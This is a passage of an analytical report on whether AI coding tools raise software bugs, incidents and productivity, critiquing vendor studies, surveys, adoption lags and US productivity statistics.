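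This design removes the differences in tasks and in what reviewers accept. It uses only human fixes from before 2021, so the human versions should contain no code from modern assistants. But the models may have seen some of those fixes in training, which would make the agents look better. The agents will also work without a developer to correct them, so the results will apply more to unsupervised agents than to how most teams use them.

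## Bugs and incidents in production

Suppose a team makes 100 changes a month and 5% of them fail in production, which is 5 failures. With AI tools, it makes 200 changes a month and 6% fail, which is 12 failures. The failure rate has risen by a fifth, but the number of failures has risen by 140%. A claim that AI has "increased bugs" is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies whether bugs are counted per change or per month.

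Multiplying the growth in changes by the growth in the failure rate gives the growth in failures, which here is 2 × 1.2, or 2.4. Most of the increase comes from the larger number of changes, because 200 changes at the old 5% rate would still have produced 10 failures. To stay at 5 failures, the team would have had to halve its failure rate.

Entelligence, a vendor, presents its customers' data as a case where the rate rose too. Weekly pull requests on its platform grew from 2,525 to 6,654 between 16 February and 4 May 2026, and weekly reverts grew from 10 to a peak of 37. These figures imply the reverted share rose from 0.40% to 0.56%. But the 37 comes from the worst week, which may not be the week with 6,654 pull requests, and the starting count of 10 could easily have been 7 or 13 by chance. At an unchanged rate, 6,654 pull requests would have produced about 26 reverts. The data are clear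 evidence that reverts increased, but only weak evidence that each change became riskier.

### What Faros measured

Faros' *The Acceleration Whiplash* (2026) analyses two years of data on 22,000 developers in more than 4,000 teams. Faros sells software that combines records from its customers' code, task-tracking and incident systems. The report compares each team's two quarters of lowest AI use with its two quarters of highest use. It includes a result only if at least six companies had data on that measure and the link with AI use was statistically significant.

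Faros found that as teams moved from low to high AI use, bugs per developer rose by 54% and bugs per pull request by 28.7%. Monthly incidents rose by 57.9% and incidents per pull request by 242.7%. Faros concludes that AI is not writing code fit for production.

The two bug figures roughly agree. Each developer merged 16.2% more pull requests, so 54% more bugs per developer should mean about 33% more bugs per pull request, close to the reported 28.7%.

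The incident figures don't agree. If incidents rose by 57.9% and pull requests by 16.2%, incidents per pull request should have risen by about 36%. For that ratio to rise by the reported 242.7%, total pull requests would have had to fall by 54%. Since each developer was merging more, this would mean the teams lost about 60% of their developers.

One possible explanation is the averaging of percentage changes, which also inflated the commit figures for GitHub developers. Faros calculated a change for each team but does not explain how it combined these changes. In this invented example, two teams have the same rise in incidents, but one merges far fewer pull requests than before, perhaps because it lost staff.

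| | Pull requests | Incidents | Incidents per pull request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team A | 100 to 200 | 10 to 16 | −20% |
| Team B | 100 to 25 | 10 to 16 | +540% |
| Average of the two teams' changes | +12.5% | +60% | +260% |
| Both teams combined | 200 to 225 | 20 to 32 | +42% |

The averages look much like the published figures, although the combined ratio rose by only 42%. Alternatively, the measures may come from different companies, since each needed data from only six. Either way, the 58% rise in monthly incidents is a better guide to what happened than the tripling.

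In its report, Faros describes the tripling as a rise in the probability that a merged pull request leads to an incident. A later Faros summary corrects this, calling the figure "a ratio, not a probability", because one pull request can be linked to several incidents and not every incident comes from the latest change. Faros counts any outage, security event or system failure that reaches users as an incident, and some of those have nothing to do with new code. *AI-Generated Code Quality* (2026), from the software training and consulting firm Ardan Labs, makes the same objection and describes the findings as observational.

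The report does not define "bug". Much of the data comes from task trackers, so the figure probably counts entries that someone labelled as bugs.

The average pull request also got 51.3% larger. If each had 28.7% more bugs and 51.3% more changed lines, bugs per changed line fell by about 15%. AI tools tend to write longer code, so this doesn't show that the code got better. Faros plans to examine in a future edition whether bugs and incidents still rise after adjusting for size.

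### What else could have raised the figures

AI use rose almost everywhere in these two years, so a team's low-use quarters mostly came before its high-use quarters. This makes the study close to a before-and-after comparison, with no group of teams that didn't adopt AI. If a product gained users, or a company started recording incidents more carefully, the extra reports would count as an effect of AI. Layoffs would also raise bugs per developer. A team that shrinks from ten people to seven and still receives 100 bug reports goes from 10 per developer to about 14, a 43% rise, even if its code hasn't changed.

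The Faros report's figures on finished work suggest that influences other than AI are large. Faros, which had no comparison group, found that epics completed per developer rose by 66%. Chen and Stratton, who had one, could rule out a rise of more than 12% in finished work after firms adopted agents. They studied whole firms and counted totals, so the two results aren't directly comparable. But if a before-and-after comparison can overstate the gains from AI by this much, it can also overstate the harm.

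The 861% rise in code churn is harder still to take literally. Faros defines churn as lines deleted divided by lines added in a quarter. A team that used to delete 3 lines for every 10 it added would now delete 29, so its codebase would be shrinking fast. That can't be typical of teams that are producing more code, and the figure probably has the same averaging problem as the incident ratio. Faros accepts that the deletions could be repairs to poor AI code or an overdue clean-up of old systems.

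Faros has a commercial interest in problems that only detailed records reveal, and several of its report's ten recommendations call for the kind of measurement it sells. Faros also reports that companies with strong engineering practices before AI suffered as much as the rest, which contradicts DORA's survey. Cortex's *AI is making engineering faster but not better* instead finds better results at organisations with strong testing and clear ownership of each service. Cortex sells tools for managing that ownership, so each vendor's finding suits its product.

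### Earlier and later figures

Earlier vendor studies also found more bugs. In a 2024 study of about 800 people, Uplevel, which sells engineering analytics, reported that developers with Copilot had a 41% higher bug rate and were no faster. The study covered an early generation of tools, so it provides little evidence about agents.

Faros's 2025 report, on more than 10,000 developers, had found a rise of only 9% in bugs per developer. Faros calls the jump to 54% a "concerning acceleration", but warns that the two reports cover different sets of companies and don't support precise year-to-year comparisons. The pull request figures show how different the sets are. High AI use went with 98% more merged pull requests per developer in 2025, and with 16.2% more in 2026. If the 2025 figures are consistent with each other, bugs per pull request fell by about 45% in that sample.

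A newer study, *The Speed Trap*, uses only the latest twelve months of data. Faros' *The AI code quality mirage* (2026) compares some of its results with those from April.

| Reported change | April 2026 | Newer study |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents per pull request | +242.7% | +14.5% |
| Monthly incidents | +57.9% | +125.4% |
| Bugs per pull request | +28.7% | +43.9% |
| Average size of a pull request | +51.3% | +71.8% |
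| Pull requests merged without review | +31.3% | +76.3% |
| Time that tasks spend in testing | +33.7% | +300.6% |

The newer incident figures are at least compatible. Incidents can rise by 125.4% while incidents per pull request rise by 14.5% if pull requests roughly double, which is plausible for teams that took up agents. Nearly all the growth in incidents would then come from the additional pull requests, as in the example of 200 changes a month. Bugs per changed line again come out about 16% lower.

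Incidents per pull request still rose by 14.5%, so the figures don't support Faros's suggestion that individual changes may now be safer than when companies first adopted AI. A study of the latest twelve months also starts from a later baseline. If the ratio had already risen 242.7% by then, another 14.5% would bring it to almost four times its original level. More likely, the 242.7% was never a good estimate.

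Some independent data point to fewer failures before release. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (Confident Commit, 2026) reports on more than 22 million workflows that CircleCI ran in August 2026. The success rate of main-branch runs had recovered from its five-year low, and developers were repairing broken main branches sooner. These are test runs, not incidents, but better testing should let fewer faults through.

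### Surveys that blame AI code

Some companies have surveyed managers about whether AI code has caused trouble. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI code causes real world production outages*, describes a survey that Undo, which sells debugging tools, published in October. The research firm Coleman Parkes ran it, according to InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026). Qodo, which sells AI code review, reports a similar survey in *89% of Enterprise Engineering Teams Have Experienced an AI-Generated Code Incident*, as does New Relic, which sells software that monitors live systems, in *The 2026 State of AI Coding Report* (2026).

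| Sponsor | Respondents | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| Undo | 300 senior engineering leaders at large US and UK companies with complex, critical software, July and August 2026 | 81% had an incident or outage linked to AI coding tools in the past six months |
| Qodo | 500 engineers and engineering leaders at large US companies, March 2026 | 89% had at least one AI-related incident, and a quarter had a complete outage caused by AI code |
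| New Relic | 200 technology leaders, 2026 | 82% had at least one production failure linked to AI code in the past six months |

The 82% comes from a report on the New Relic survey by IT Brief UK.

These percentages are high partly because large companies have many incidents. Suppose a company used AI in 30% of its changes, and those changes were as safe as the others. If changes caused five incidents in six months, the chance that at least one involved AI would be 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. With ten incidents it would be 97%. The surveys' results are therefore what we'd expect even if AI-written code were no riskier than human code. To show extra risk, a survey would also have to ask how many incidents came from changes made without AI, and how many such changes there were.

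The respondents also decided what counted as "linked". Where nearly every developer uses an assistant, a manager could link almost any faulty change to AI.

According to Stokel-Walker, leaders in Undo's survey estimated that engineers spent an average of 16.9 hours a week debugging and 9.8 producing code, and 79% said release cycles were no faster than before AI. The survey has no figure for debugging time before AI. The leaders also estimated that 35% of AI code reached production before their teams fully understood it, a share few companies could measure. Lightrun's *The State of AI-Powered Engineering 2026* (2026) reports that 43% of AI-generated code needs manual debugging in production. Few companies could measure that either, and the figure is based on the experience of 200 operations leaders. Lightrun sells debugging tools.

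New Relic asked a more useful question, about change over time, and 78% of the 200 leaders it surveyed said that incidents had increased. Yet 94% also rated AI code as better than human code at review. Faros attributes the contrast to AI's clear names and tidy style, which hide faults until the code runs under real conditions. Both answers could also be right, because AI code can fail less often and still cause more incidents if there is enough of it.

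### Outages with a published cause

Unlike a survey, a company's own account of an outage can show how a particular failure happened. Spotify, which has used AI to greatly increase its number of code changes, had several visible failures in 2026. In *AI Changed How Spotify Builds*, Singer, the company's head of technology and platforms, links AI to some of them but does not blame poor AI-written code.

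In one failure, an automated upgrade to outside software that Spotify's services depend on passed the company's checks, then broke in production and affected users. Spotify had run automatic changes like this for years before agents, and over the past year it has extended the same system to changes that agents write. Singer does not specify whether an agent wrote the faulty upgrade. Spotify added several safeguards in response, including moving automated changes into the working hours of the teams that own the software.

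Demand for AI also contributed to outages by leaving less spare computing capacity across the industry. When Spotify moved traffic away from a failing region earlier in the year, the other regions had less room for it, and users noticed problems that would once have been trivial. A study that measures incidents per pull request would count those failures against the company's developers.

On 24 June, podcast episodes that normally appear within minutes took hours, for ordinary reasons. A scheduled batch job was competing with new episodes for computing power, a recent quality improvement had increased the computing power each episode needed, and a scheduling bug had cut throughput by about 10%.

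Faster work may also be letting small regressions build up in Spotify's mobile app. Singer explains that each release can look healthy even as they accumulate. If a check flags any release that slows the app by 5%, twenty releases that each slow it by 1% would all pass, and the app would end up 22% slower. A team that ships twice as often would reach that point in half the time. Singer doesn't think AI code is inherently worse, but says quality checks have to keep up with the pace. Spotify has a reputation to protect, though the account includes several of the company's own mistakes.

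Outsiders can also blame AI for failures it didn't cause. *AI code quality* (Hall, 2026) gives the example of the October 2025 failure of DynamoDB, a database service that much of Amazon's cloud depends on. Two automated processes interfered with each other and erased the network address that other programs used to find the service. Amazon publicly attributed the failure to a defect in that automation, not to AI-written code.

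A few companies report higher output without more failures. According to *AI engineering productivity anything but normal*, an investor's blog post, output per engineer at Replit tripled while incidents stayed flat. But Replit sells an AI coding service, and the post collects favourable examples.

### When AI finds old bugs

Bug counts can also rise because developers find more of the existing bugs. Suppose a program contains 1,000 undiscovered bugs, and each month its developers add 50 and find and fix 5% of the total. They find 50 a month, so the total stays the same. If AI tools double the share they find to 10%, they find 100 bugs in the first month, although the new code is no worse. A year later they are finding about 64 a month. The monthly count eventually returns to 50, with half as many bugs left in the program. Someone who compared only the first few months with the months before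 could wrongly conclude that AI had nearly doubled the number of bugs being added.

During the period Faros studied, the share of pull requests that AI agents reviewed rose from zero to 25%. Faros also reports that when it ran an AI reviewer on 28 pull requests that people had already approved and merged, the tool flagged critical problems in every one. Some may have been false alarms, since the tool itself decided what was critical. But if a team logs findings like these as bugs, the added review will raise its bugs per pull request even if the code is no worse.

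Security counts have the same weakness. *93% of developers use AI coding tools* cites a count by the security company Black Duck in which known vulnerabilities per codebase rose from 280 to 581. A known vulnerability is a published security flaw, often in open-source code that many companies reuse. When researchers publish a flaw in a widely used component, the count rises for every program that contains it, even those nobody has changed in years. The count also rises when developers add more outside components, which AI tools make easy, so the doubling could come from riskier development habits, better searching for flaws, or both.

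Incidents are less prone to this problem because users notice a failed service whether or not anyone is looking for bugs. The rise in monthly incidents is therefore better evidence of harm than the rise in bugs, although record-keeping and the thresholds for declaring an incident can change too. A company could trace each bug to the commit that introduced it and count only bugs in recent code. This method makes many errors, but it would avoid blaming this year's tools for a ten-year-old mistake.

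## Adoption lags and when effects can become visible

Productivity gains from a new tool can take a long time to appear in any figure. Few developers try the tool on the day it launches, and those who do may use it only occasionally for months. The code they write with it then has to reach users, bugs in that code can go unnoticed for years, and researchers have to collect and publish data.

Suppose a company launches a coding agent in February 2025. A developer first tries it in June, relies on it daily from December, and uses it to build a feature that customers get in February 2026. A study with data to the end of 2025 would count this developer as an adopter for half a year and find nothing shipped. That result could be accurate for 2025 but a poor predictor of 2026.

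### From launch to first use

Developers were quick to take up AI tools in general. In the yearly survey by the programming site Stack Overflow, 44% of respondents used them in 2023, 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025, according to its *A look back before we look forward* (2026). Google's *2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) reports that half of the AI users in DORA's 2025 survey had started by April 2024, 17 months after ChatGPT appeared.

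The delay between launch and widespread adoption varies by tool. Anthropic launched Claude Code in February 2025, but in the GitHub data of Demirer and colleagues, weekly new users rose sharply only around the release of a stronger model, Opus 4, in late May. New users of Codex jumped in early June, when OpenAI gave its agents internet access. GitHub launched its autonomous agent in May, but adoption sped up only in late summer and autumn.

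General figures on AI use don't show how new agents were in 2025. In DORA's survey that June and July, 90% of respondents used AI at work, but 61% said they never used "agent mode", which Google defined as AI working in the background, possibly without direct oversight. This is the category closest to an autonomous agent. 38% said they never used AI to make broad, coordinated changes to a codebase, which is closer to using an interactive agent.

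Use of agents has since grown a lot. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports that 59% of 1,100 people surveyed in late April 2026 used agents at work, up from 31% in the 2025 survey. In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), published in October, 66% of AI users worked with coding agents. Unsupervised use seems to have grown much less. In the April survey, 63% rarely or never let agents run entirely on autopilot, and 60% blocked them from making system changes without approval.

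These surveys are a rough guide to trends. The share of respondents who used no AI rose from 14% in 2025 to 21% in April 2026. Few developers are likely to have given up AI, so the April survey probably reached a different mix of people. Our World in Data points out that Stack Overflow changed its question about AI use in 2026, and that frequent visitors to the site are more likely to see the survey. Many developers now visit less because they ask an AI instead, so the survey may miss some of the heaviest AI users.

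### From first use to heavy use

Most studies count both someone who tried an agent once and someone who runs one all day as adopters. In mid-2025, the median AI user in DORA's survey had spent two hours with AI on their latest working day, and only 7% always turned to it to solve a problem. About 17% of respondents used agent mode daily. In Stack Overflow's surveys, daily use of agents at work rose from 14% in 2025 to 37% in April 2026.

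Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), the main survey for that year, suggests still heavier use. Among people who use coding assistants or agents, 73% do so daily. The survey also reports that 80% of respondents used AI for at least an hour a day. That figure probably covers only daily users, because Stack Overflow's summary describes the related figure for four or more hours as a share of daily users. Fewer than half of the 30,903 respondents answered the questions on attitudes to AI.

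Heavy use is also concentrated. Khosravani and Mockus found no Claude configuration files in their December 2024 snapshot of public code, but found them in 21,078 projects by April 2026. Half of those projects had at most three distinct files or file versions, while the top 1% had at least 211. In Stack Overflow's April survey, daily use of agents ranged from 55% in financial technology to 17% in energy, though the survey's 1,100 respondents were spread over many industries, so each group was small.

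Commits signed by Claude Code passed 5% of all public commits on GitHub in early 2026, where the series of Demirer and colleagues ends. DX's *AI in engineering* (2026) puts adoption among developers close to 100% in the second quarter of 2026, and the AI-written share of merged code at more than half. The two shares can't be joined into one trend, because DX's figure describes company code and doesn't depend on a signature. Neither share measures extra output. If Claude Code wrote 5% of commits, total commits would be unchanged if people would otherwise have written all of them by hand, and 5.3% higher than without it if nobody would have.

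### Why a real gain can hide in the totals

If 20% of developers use agents and each of them ships 20% more releases, roughly the gain that Demirer and colleagues estimated for interactive agents, total releases rise by 4% (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 1.2 = 1.04). This assumes that users and non-users shipped equally often before adoption.

Totals often move by more than that for other reasons. Appfigures counted almost 6% more new iOS apps in 2024 than in 2023, before interactive agents arrived. Suppose monthly releases typically vary by 10% around their average, independently from month to month. The difference between the 12-month averages before and after a given date then has a standard error (the typical size of a chance difference) of 10% × √(2/12), or about 4%, so chance alone would often produce a gain of 4%.

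Researchers usually want an effect to be about twice its standard error. Detecting a 4% gain by that standard would take 50 months of data on each side, or more than eight years in all. If every developer used agents and total releases rose by 20%, two months on each side would be enough. The amount of data needed is inversely proportional to the square of the effect, so an effect can go undetected for years and then become visible soon after adoption spreads.

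The same calculation, applied to Stack Overflow's figures for daily use, gives a gain in total releases of 2.8% in 2025 and 7.4% in April 2026. The growth over that year is about 4.5%, spread over many months with no sharp break, so it would look much like an ordinary trend.

The effect on total releases depends on who adopts as well as how many do. If the 20% of developers who used agents had been making half of all releases, a 20% gain for each would raise the total by 10%. But in the GitHub data, the developers with the most releases had no detectable gain, which makes the increase in the total smaller.

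### From written code to shipped product

Most teams release finished code within days or weeks. In DORA's 2025 survey, 56% of respondents said a change took less than a week to go from commit to production, 28% said it took between a week and a month, and 15% said it took longer. About 55% deployed less often than once a week, including 24% who deployed less often than once a month.

A new release usually needs many commits, and Demirer and colleagues found that releases rose gradually after developers adopted interactive agents. Relative to the comparison group, adopters changed almost 20 times as many lines in the first week as before and had 25% fewer releases. Some of that shortfall may be artificial, because the researchers chose comparison developers who had opened a pull request on the matching date and so may have been close to a release.

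AI tools have so far done little to shorten the work of deploying and running software. In Stack Overflow's 2026 survey, 67% of respondents who develop with AI used it to write code in areas they already knew and 61% to debug, but only 20% used it to deploy, run or troubleshoot live systems.

### Stronger models or more practice

Some supporters of AI tools expect gains to grow as developers learn to use them. The GitHub data allow a partial test. The table gives the estimated gain in weekly commits by time since adoption.

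| Tool | Weeks 1–10 | Weeks 11–20 | Weeks 21–30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete (2022) | 61% | 40% | 36% |
| Interactive agents, all | 115% | 90% | 109% |
| Claude Code | 186% | 140% | 199% |
| OpenAI Codex | 107% | 74% | 94% |
| Copilot's interactive agent | 107% | 51% | 43% |

Developers made 259% more commits in the first week after adopting an interactive agent than they had before, but most of that increase was gone by about week five. For Claude Code and Codex, the gain rose again after week 20. This second rise could come from practice or from better models, since many of these developers reached week 20 in the winter of 2025–26, after Anthropic and OpenAI had released new models.

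To separate the effect of practice from that of new models, Demirer and colleagues looked only at people who adopted a tool within three weeks of its launch. Because they all started at about the same time, any change can be matched to a date. Practice should produce a gradual rise, and a new model a sudden one. Among Claude Code's earliest users, the gain fell after an initial burst and levelled off while Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 were Anthropic's best models, then rose sharply after Opus 4.5 came out on 24 November 2025.

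By contrast, the gain for Copilot's earliest users did not rise after the first burst, despite months of practice over the second half of 2022. They adopted autocomplete in mid-2022, and GitHub didn't update the underlying model until February 2023. Demirer and colleagues also cite Sarkar and Melas-Kyriazi, who found that weekly messages to Cursor's agent rose 44% after the releases of Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in late 2025, mostly for more complex tasks.

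This is good evidence that models matter, but it doesn't rule out a benefit from practice. The chart of Claude Code's earliest users stops around the end of 2025, little more than a month after Opus 4.5 appeared. A new model may prompt a burst of experimenting, as a new tool does, so part of the rise may have faded later. The 199% for all Claude Code users in weeks 21 to 30, which includes data up to March 2026, suggests that not all of it did. The earliest users had nine months' experience when the model arrived, and may have got more out of it than a beginner would. Comparing them with people who started using Claude Code in December 2025 would test this.

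Commits also don't reflect some kinds of learning. Developers can learn to write better instructions on their own, but changing how code is reviewed or building better tests requires a team decision. Chen and Stratton found that the gains inside firms disappeared around code review, where one person's practice makes little difference. Organisational learning could therefore still matter for finished work even if individual practice adds little code.

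If models drive most of the gain in coding, a new model can increase that gain within weeks, because developers get it as an update to a tool they already use. There is then almost no delay before first use or heavy use. Estimates would also go out of date quickly, and a study's dates could matter as much as its design.

### The J-curve

Economists call a slower kind of lag a *J-curve*, in which measured productivity falls after firms adopt a new technology and later rises above its starting level.

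Suppose a company's 100 engineers finish 100 features a month. To get more from agents, ten of them stop building features and instead write automated tests, document the team's unwritten rules and redesign code review. The company now finishes 90 features with the same payroll, so measured productivity is down 10%. But that measure leaves out the lasting value of the ten engineers' work. If their work is worth what it cost, true output is still equivalent to 100 features.

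A year later the work is done, all 100 engineers are building features again, and each finishes 1.2 a month. The company ships 120 features a month, 20% more than at the start and 33% more than at the low point. Measured productivity is now overstated, because part of the gain is a return on last year's uncounted investment. In this simple example, the earlier dip was a measurement error and the company lost nothing.

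The dip can also be a real loss. For *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) worked with the US Census Bureau to survey manufacturers about their use of AI in 2017 and 2021, and combined the answers with data on tens of thousands of businesses. Businesses that used more AI were less productive at first. A one-standard-deviation rise in the AI index went with 1.33% lower total factor productivity (output relative to all inputs, including labour and machines).

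An estimate meant to isolate the causal effect of adoption was a loss of about 44%. It applies only to businesses whose decision to adopt depended on whether they had people with AI skills, and McElheran and colleagues don't regard it as typical. Firms that were already highly digital probably lost much less.

Early adopters that survived grew faster afterwards. Among younger plants, the same rise in AI use was associated with about 2% higher growth in labour productivity from 2017 to 2021. Across firms of all ages, greater AI use was associated with 0.8% growth in employment over four years, while the sector's employment shrank by 1.5%. These figures exclude firms that closed, so they overstate the recovery for adopters as a whole.

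The researchers attribute the early losses to costly adjustment as well as poor measurement. Factories accumulated unfinished goods, bought more robots and cut staff. At older plants, about half of the productivity loss came from abandoning management practices that had worked well. A company with this kind of dip has become worse at something, rather than made a hidden investment that will pay off later.

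The study is the most detailed test of the J-curve for AI, but it offers little evidence about how long a dip might last in software. The researchers don't know the exact year each business adopted AI, and their performance data end in 2022, before most programmers had an LLM. The factories mostly used other kinds of AI, such as software that inspects products by camera. Software teams could adjust faster because they don't have to rearrange a production line, although old code may slow them down as old plants slowed manufacturers.

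A weakness of the J-curve argument is that its supporters can use it to explain any result. If output rises after firms adopt AI, they can say that the tools work, and if output stays flat or falls, they can say that firms are still investing.

The J-curve becomes testable if its supporters say in advance when the gains should arrive and point to the investment while it is happening, for instance in hours spent on tests and training. Firms that started earlier should also recover earlier. Chen and Stratton's data come closest to such a test in software, but show neither a clear dip nor a clear recovery in finished work. That would fit a small gain, no gain, or a gain that adjustment costs have so far cancelled. The J-curve will be much more convincing if early adopters pull ahead of later ones that have the same tools.

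### From events to published data

Survey results come out fastest. DORA closed its 2025 survey on 21 July, and Salva (2025) announced the results on 23 September in *How are developers using AI?* Studies that follow people over time take longer. The 27 May 2026 paper by Demirer and colleagues uses commits up to March, but its preferred estimates come from weeks 21 to 30 after adoption. Anyone who adopted an agent after mid-November 2025 had not reached week 21 when the data ended, so those estimates don't include anyone who started with Opus 4.5.

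The table shows the period and tools that each main study covers.

| Study | Period of the data | Tools |
|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | May–June 2022 | Copilot autocomplete |
| Cui and colleagues | Trials starting from September 2022 to autumn 2023 | Copilot |
| Paradis and colleagues | June–July 2024 | Google's internal autocomplete and editing tools |
| METR, first trial | Early 2025 | Mostly Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet |
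| He, Miller and colleagues | Up to August 2025 | Cursor |
| Kraishan | Pull requests from December 2024 to July 2025, followed for 90 days | Five coding agents |
| METR, second trial | From August 2025, published February 2026 | Agents such as Claude Code and Codex |
| DX, study of pull requests | November 2024 to February 2026 | Any AI tool |
| Demirer and colleagues | 2022 for autocomplete; 2025 to March 2026 for agents; app stores to May 2026 | Copilot, Claude Code, Codex |
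| Chen and Stratton | January 2021 to March 2026 | Assistants and agents at 718 firms |
| He, Agarwal and colleagues | Early 2025 to April 2026 | One company's AI tools |
| CircleCI | September 2025, March 2026 and August 2026 | Not recorded |
| METR, comparison of models | Published 30 November 2026 | Fable 5 against Opus 4.6 |

The two largest studies that compare adopters with others both end in March 2026, before the models of autumn 2026 were released. Later data are more limited because CircleCI's August figures and the store counts up to November don't record who used a coding agent, and METR's latest study covers only one task.

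Repeating the GitHub study on newer models would also be hard. For a tool launched on 1 October 2026, week 30 falls in late April 2027. The study compares adopters with developers from one year earlier. People adopting in late 2026 would be compared with developers from late 2025, many of whom already used agents, so the result would show the gain over older agents and not over working without AI. When a new model arrives as an update, there is no adoption date to measure from. Researchers would have to compare tools that got the model with tools that didn't, or use a comparison group from several years earlier, though much else has changed since.

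## Software in the productivity statistics

Statistical offices count output and hours for whole industries by the same method each year, without needing to know who used an AI tool or when they started. If coding assistants have made software companies much more productive, the official productivity figures should rise. These figures are much less useful for explaining why productivity rose, and they capture little of the software that companies write for themselves.

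### Sales, prices and hours

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) calculates an industry's real output by adjusting its sales for price changes. Software publishers, which sell ready-made programs, are the clearest case. In 2024 their sales rose 11.3%, from $497 billion to $553 billion, according to the BLS's *Sectoral Output for Information*. Their prices rose 7.2%, according to its *Sectoral Output Price Deflator for Information*, so real output rose 3.8% (1.113 ÷ 1.072). Hours worked fell 0.3%, so output per hour rose about 4%.

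Measured productivity depends heavily on the price index. Suppose a publisher adds an AI feature and charges 7% more. Statisticians will record a price rise and no extra output if they treat the new version as the same product, but 7% more output if they think the feature is worth the extra money. If the whole price rise of 2024 had been payment for better software, the industry's productivity would have grown by almost 12%. In the Federal Reserve staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) suggest that AI features may explain part of the recent rise in software prices.

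Output per hour can also rise without anyone working faster. If a software publisher replaces some of its programmers with an outside contractor, its sales stay the same but its employees' hours fall, so its measured productivity rises.

### Software publishers since 2019

The table gives yearly growth for US software publishers. It combines the Bureau of Labor Statistics series *Labor Productivity for Information*, *Real Sectoral Output for Information* and *Hours Worked for Information*. The 2020 figures for output and output per hour are back-calculated from the six-year averages in the bureau's *Productivity and Costs by Industry* (2026).

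| Year | Real output | Hours worked | Output per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | +9.5% | +9.5% | 0% |
| 2021 | +11.8% | +8.8% | +2.7% |
| 2022 | +15.3% | +14.7% | +0.5% |
| 2023 | +11.4% | +4.2% | +6.9% |
| 2024 | +3.8% | −0.3% | +4.0% |
| 2025 | +12.1% | −0.7% | +12.9% |

Productivity grew by about 1% a year from 2019 to 2022 and by about 8% a year from 2022 to 2025. The 2025 gain was the largest among the 30 service industries in the bureau's release. Productivity growth sped up because growth in hours worked fell from 11% a year to 1%, while output growth slowed only from about 12% a year to 9%. This could have happened because companies needed fewer programmers for the same work, or because they had hired too many people and stopped hiring.

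The industry's productivity growth varies widely from year to year. From 2005 to 2019 it averaged about 3.5% and ranged from −5.5% to +9.7%, according to an older edition of the productivity series. The standard deviation was about 4 points, so growth of 12.9% is unusually high. Productivity has grown faster without AI, however. After the dot-com crash, publishers cut their hours by 23% between 2001 and 2004, and output per hour rose by 36%, compared with about 25% from 2022 to 2025.

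Revisions can also be as large as the effect researchers are looking for. In June 2025, BLS put 2023 productivity growth at 0.5%, which showed no pickup. After bringing in a new economic census and a new annual survey, it revised that figure to 6.9%. The estimate of hours barely changed, but estimated output growth rose from about 4.7% to 11.4%. BLS still treats output for 2024 and 2025 as preliminary in most industries, and a revision of the same size in the other direction would halve the 2025 gain.

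Some of the recent growth may come from selling AI rather than from programming with it. Carollo and colleagues find that companies that make AI models now account for a noticeable share of the software industry's output. Suppose an industry sells $600 billion of software a year, and new AI companies add $30 billion with a few thousand staff. If statisticians place those companies in the same industry, its output per hour rises by almost 5%, even if no programmer works faster.

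### Programming services

Companies that write software to order belong to the computer systems design industry, which also includes IT consulting. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) release on service industries has no productivity figure for this industry. A rough substitute is real value added (sales minus the cost of bought-in goods and services, adjusted for prices) divided by hours worked. The table takes value added from the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Real Gross Domestic Product* series, which ends in 2024, and hours from the BLS series *Hours Worked for Professional, Scientific, and Technical Services*.

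| Year | Real value added | Hours worked | Value added per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | +7.6% | −1.2% | +8.9% |
| 2021 | +17.2% | +4.5% | +12.2% |
| 2022 | +9.9% | +4.9% | +4.8% |
| 2023 | +7.1% | +0.5% | +6.6% |
| 2024 | +7.2% | −2.3% | +9.8% |
| 2025 | – | −0.2% | – |

Value added per hour grew by about 8.6% a year from 2019 to 2022 and by about 8.2% a year from 2022 to 2024. These companies do more programming per dollar of sales than publishers do, so a large early effect of coding assistants should have been at least as visible here. The table shows no change of pace through 2024, but it ends just before interactive agents arrived.

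### Fewer hours, and two explanations

Software publishers employed 655,000 people in 2025. Their total hours fell by 0.9% between 2023 and 2025, and hours in computer systems design fell by 2.5%. These small declines followed rapid growth, especially at publishers, where hours rose by 37% between 2019 and 2022. The figures include salespeople and lawyers and leave out programmers who work for banks or hospitals, so the number of programmers may have changed by a different amount.

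Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, blames the job cuts on overhiring during and after the pandemic. He calls AI an excuse, according to *AI真的提高了生产力了吗* (冯, 2026). An executive whose company had publicly blamed AI for its layoffs told him privately that it was "right-sizing". Stephen Brown of the consultancy Capital Economics accepts that overhiring probably explains the earlier cuts. But the cuts continued while the technology sector's output boomed, and he concludes that AI "is making a large contribution to productivity growth", according to Ma (2026).

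The timing suggests that overhiring was at first the main cause of the slowdown in hours. Publishers' hours rose by almost 15% in 2022 and stopped growing by 2024, before agents were available. Higher interest rates and the 2022 tax change would also have discouraged hiring in those years.

Brown's argument is stronger for 2025, but rising output with fewer staff isn't a clear sign of AI in this industry. Selling another copy of a finished program takes almost no extra work, so publishers can raise output for years on code they have already written. Carollo and colleagues find some effect of AI on people early in their careers and in a few narrow occupations, but describe the overall effect on jobs as small and somewhat mixed. Chen and Stratton's firm-level estimates showed no significant change in employment.

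### Software that nobody sells

*AI and the rise of software investment* (Maharaj, Forshay and Janocha Redmond, 2026) divides business software into three categories. Prepackaged software is sold off the shelf, custom software is made to order by another company, and *own-account software* is what a business develops for itself. BLS counts an industry's output as what it sells to buyers outside the industry. A payment system that a bank's own programmers write is therefore not part of any software industry's output.

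The US national accounts, which the Bureau of Economic Analysis compiles, count own-account software, meaning software a company makes for its own use, as an investment by that company. Because this software has no sale price, statisticians value it largely at what it cost to make, which is mostly the pay of the people who worked on it.

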